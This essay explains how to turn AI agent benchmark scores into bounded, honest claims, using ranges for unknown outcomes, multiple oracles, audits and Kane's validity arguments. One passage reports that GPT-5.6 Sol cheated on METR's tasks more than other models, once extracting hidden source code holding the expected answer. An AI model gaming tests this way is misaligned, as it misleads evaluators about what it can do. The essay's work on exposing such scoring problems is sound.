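
The lower end of the range counts every unknown as a failure, and the upper end counts each one as a success. This method has been applied to five benchmarks for AI agents.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the evidence supports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
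| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0% |

The AndroidWorld score could be right, since it lies inside the range the evidence allows. But a success rate of 16% would also fit the evidence, because half of the runs lack a usable record of the phone's final state. For τ³-bench's retail tasks, the outcome of only one of the 300 runs is unknown, but the score is still at least six points above the highest success rate the evidence allows, because the benchmark accepted runs that the checklist contradicts.

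Dropping the runs whose outcomes are unknown for lack of evidence gives a fair estimate only if those runs succeeded about as often as the others. For AndroidWorld, the estimate would be 32%. If the dropped runs are mostly of one kind, there is no reason to expect their success rate to be similar.

A narrow range doesn't guarantee that a score is right. AppWorld's range is a single point, so the records are enough to determine whether each run met the benchmark's own definition of success. But Gao and Zhou found that stricter checks expose blind spots in its oracle. Their labels also depend on their checklists, which can be wrong like any other specification.

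*AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) points out that the range isn't a confidence interval either. It describes the runs that took place and doesn't account for chance in which tasks and runs were included. More runs with equally poor records would leave it just as wide.

The range also assumes that every unknown run either succeeded or failed. In one of Ruiqi Gao's experiments, agents needed an answer from a trusted person to know what a document should contain, but they never received it. Of the six runs that finished, one broke a rule and five remained unresolved, so the formula gives a success rate between 0% and 83%. Better records wouldn't narrow that range, because the task didn't define success without the missing answer.

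### Reporting several oracles or scoring rules

An evaluator who has several oracles and no good reason to prefer one can report the lowest and highest scores. The RNA designs succeeded on 43 of 60 targets according to the predictor that the design procedure had optimised against, but on only 2 of those 43 according to ProbKnot, which the procedure had never used. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that 15% to 60% of other leading designs were judged to have formed the desired crossing folds, depending on the predictor.

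The truth can lie outside the range of results from several oracles, because the oracles can share mistakes. Adding a very strict or very lenient oracle widens the range without adding information about the designs. Readers therefore need to know how the oracles differ and which ones the designer used during the search.

The same oracle can give very different results under different scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended mainly on how METR scored these attempts.

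| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This measures how often the model succeeded within the rules, but it may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

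Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. The two higher estimates therefore describe tasks much longer than any the model attempted. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and averaging them would hide why they differ.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, because the model's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that it wasn't far ahead of existing models. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that evidence, and OpenAI had supplied the benchmark results. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. It says the review didn't change its conclusions, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation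 as formal oversight.

### The parts of a bounded claim

A bounded claim gives readers enough information to see how far a result reaches. It has six parts.

| Part | What readers need to know |
|---|---|
| Oracle and version | what accepted or rejected the outputs, and with which software and settings |
| Cases | which tasks, how many, and where they came from |
| Selection | how many attempts there were, which ones count, and what the evaluator left out |
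| Audit and result | who checked the oracle, on which outputs, and how often it was wrong |
| Inference to the target property | why passing should indicate the property in the claim |
| What would overturn it | a result that would make the evaluator withdraw or narrow the claim |

Version numbers matter because the supporting software determines what a model can see and do. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that the same model can therefore look competent with one set of software and helpless with another. The study also recommends publishing the evidence behind each verdict. When researchers withheld the screenshots from two AI reviewers, one changed 12 of its verdicts and the other 13.

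Liang and colleagues are unusually open about how they selected problems. They had planned to use a new set of contest problems only if each of two sources supplied at least 40 problems with 20 faulty programs each. One source had only 36, so they lowered the requirement to 18 faulty programs per problem before running any model. They report this change and describe the set as "qualification-amended", which lets readers decide how much the change matters. They also give a table showing which parts of the study they planned in advance and which they added later.

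Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks for AI agents and found that eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. None of the ten met all of the researchers' criteria for reporting.

### Rewriting a claim

The steps below revise an invented claim, "Model M correctly fixes 60% of software bugs." Each step replaces something the evaluator doesn't know with something they do know.

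1. *Oracle.* Nobody observed that the bugs were correctly fixed. M's patches passed version 2.1 of a benchmark's tests.
2. *Cases.* The benchmark doesn't cover software bugs in general. M's patches passed for 300 of 500 bugs from 12 Python projects.
3. *Selection.* M had one attempt at each bug. But its developers had tried three prompts on the same 500 bugs and reported the best result. Even if the prompts were equally good, picking the luckiest could add up to about two points on average.
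4. *Audit.* Two engineers re-judged 100 random patches that had passed and found 15 wrong. They also re-judged 100 that had failed and found 4 right. Applied to all 500, these rates give 255 + 8 = 263 correct patches, or about 53%, with a range of roughly 49% to 56%.
5. *Inference.* The engineers asked whether each patch fixed the reported bug. They didn't ask whether the project's maintainers would accept it. The original repairs were also public before M's training ended, so M may have remembered some of them.
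6. *What would overturn it.* If M does much worse on similar bugs reported after its training ended, the result is a poor guide to how it handles new bugs.

The claim might now read as follows.

> With the best of three prompts, M's patches passed the benchmark's tests (version 2.1) for 60% of 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. Two engineers re-judged 200 of the patches, and their verdicts suggest that about 53% of all the patches fixed the reported bug. M may have seen some of the repairs in training, so we won't know how well it does on new bugs until someone tests it on bugs reported after its training.

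This is much longer than the original, and most headlines have no room for it. A short version could still be accurate, such as "M's patches passed the tests for 60% of 500 Python bugs, and about 53% appear to be correct."

### Saying what a study does not claim

The passage headed "What we do not claim" in Chen's October 2026 audit of τ-bench is a good model. In it, Chen reports completing the audit on one benchmark, with a second set of tasks and an artificial test domain, and says that the method did not transfer to another benchmark. Chen therefore claims to offer an auditing approach that works on the software studied, "not a general-purpose framework".

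The passage works because Chen names a conclusion that readers might well draw, gives the evidence against it, and says what they can conclude instead. A general remark that every study has limitations would do none of this. Chen also reports the failed transfer as a finding and explains why it failed, so anyone who wants to use the method elsewhere can check in advance whether they will have the same problem.

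Another of Chen's experiments shows how much such a boundary can matter. Chen varied the language a simulated customer wrote in and measured how often one agent stalled, meaning it sent a string of near-empty replies.

| Tasks | Customer writes in English | Customer writes in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 6.5% | 13.2% |
| Airline | 9.7% | 4.3% |

The agent was less reliable in Chinese on the retail tasks but more reliable in Chinese on the airline tasks, and both differences were too large to put down to chance. Chen therefore limits the retail finding to that setting and does not claim that Chinese has a general effect on reliability.

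In Chen's evaluation, translating only the descriptions of the agent's tools into Chinese appeared to prevent slightly more stalling than translating everything the agent reads. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, and its confidence interval excluded zero. But the two sets of runs came from different periods, and the service that provided the models could have changed in between. Chen says that running both conditions in the same period, in reverse order, would settle the question, and that nobody has done so.

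Chen and colleagues grade their findings instead of listing limits separately. They call a finding exact if they proved it, established if its 95% interval excludes zero under their strictest analysis, weak if the evidence favors one direction without meeting that standard, and not established if the interval includes zero. By this rule, their main audit has one exact finding, three established, one weak and one not established. They admit that no dated public record confirms their claim that they fixed the rule in advance.

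### From a score to a decision

Most people read a score to make a decision. The American measurement researcher Michael Kane developed a method for examining each step from the score to the decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes its two parts. The interpretation or use argument is a statement of what someone wants to conclude from the score, and the validity argument is an assessment of whether the evidence supports that conclusion. Kane treats validity as a property of the conclusion or the use, so calling a test valid makes sense only if you say what it is valid for.

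In Kane's scheme, a typical argument has four steps. Suppose a company wants to let M repair its software without human review.

| Step | What the company has to assume | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | a passing patch fixes the bug | an audit of accepted and rejected patches |
| Generalisation | M would do about as well on other bugs of the same kind | a random sample of bugs, with a margin of error |
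| Extrapolation | M would do about as well on the company's own bugs | a trial on those bugs |
| Decision | unreviewed patches would save more than they cost | the cost of a review and the cost of a bad patch |

Evidence for one step can't make up for a lack of evidence at another. A perfect audit of the tests would support the scoring step but give the company no evidence about its own bugs. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) warns that the argument fails if an early assumption has no support, because the later steps rely on it. If the four steps were independent and each were 90% likely to hold, the chance that all four held would be only about 66%.

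*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) uses Kane's method to examine SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that researchers have used to test whether programs understand language. Each step needs a warrant (a general reason for taking it) and backing (evidence for the warrant). For the extrapolation step in the table, the warrant might be that the company's bugs resemble the benchmark's, and the backing might be a comparison of the two sets of bugs.

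Because validity depends on use, the same scores can support one decision and not another. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, give the example of ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems with numerical scores. If an evaluator records only whether an agent beat the median human, the top ten agents tie. That may be enough for someone who wants to know whether an agent can match a typical contestant, but choosing the best agent requires the contest scores, which do separate the ten.

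Kane's method can't determine how much evidence is enough, and anyone determined to defend a test can write a persuasive argument for it. But writing out the steps makes it harder to support only the easy ones. Without them, an evaluator who has spent months auditing the tests may not notice that nobody has tried the model on the company's own code.

### Caveats that would change a decision

Someone might object that if authors must state the limits of every result, they will paste in the same paragraph each time and readers will learn to skip it. A long list of limits can also protect the author more than it helps the reader, since whatever goes wrong later will already be on it.

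The objection is right about many caveats. "Benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance" applies to every benchmark, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. It would be better to ask whether each caveat would change a reader's decision if it were true than to leave caveats out, as most of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined already do.

Suppose the oracle behind the 60% score has a false reject rate of 5% and a false accept rate between 10% and 30%. The true share of right answers is then between 46% and 59%. A company that will use the model if it's right at least 40% of the time can ignore the uncertainty, but one that requires at least 50% should pay for a better audit before deciding.

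The same caveat can therefore matter to one reader and not to another. Dong and colleagues report that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. Someone choosing between two neighbours should give the ranking little weight and might reasonably pick the cheaper one. Errors of that size are unlikely to matter to someone choosing between agents that score 80% and 40%.

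Evaluators can state how wrong the oracle would have to be to reverse a result. Suppose model A passes 64% of tasks and model B passes 60%, and an audit puts the false accept rate at 10% and the false reject rate at 5% for both. A's lead disappears if its false accept rate is really about 20% while B's is still 10%. Readers can then check whether the audit was large enough to rule out 20%, and whether A's mistakes are likely to be harder to catch than B's.
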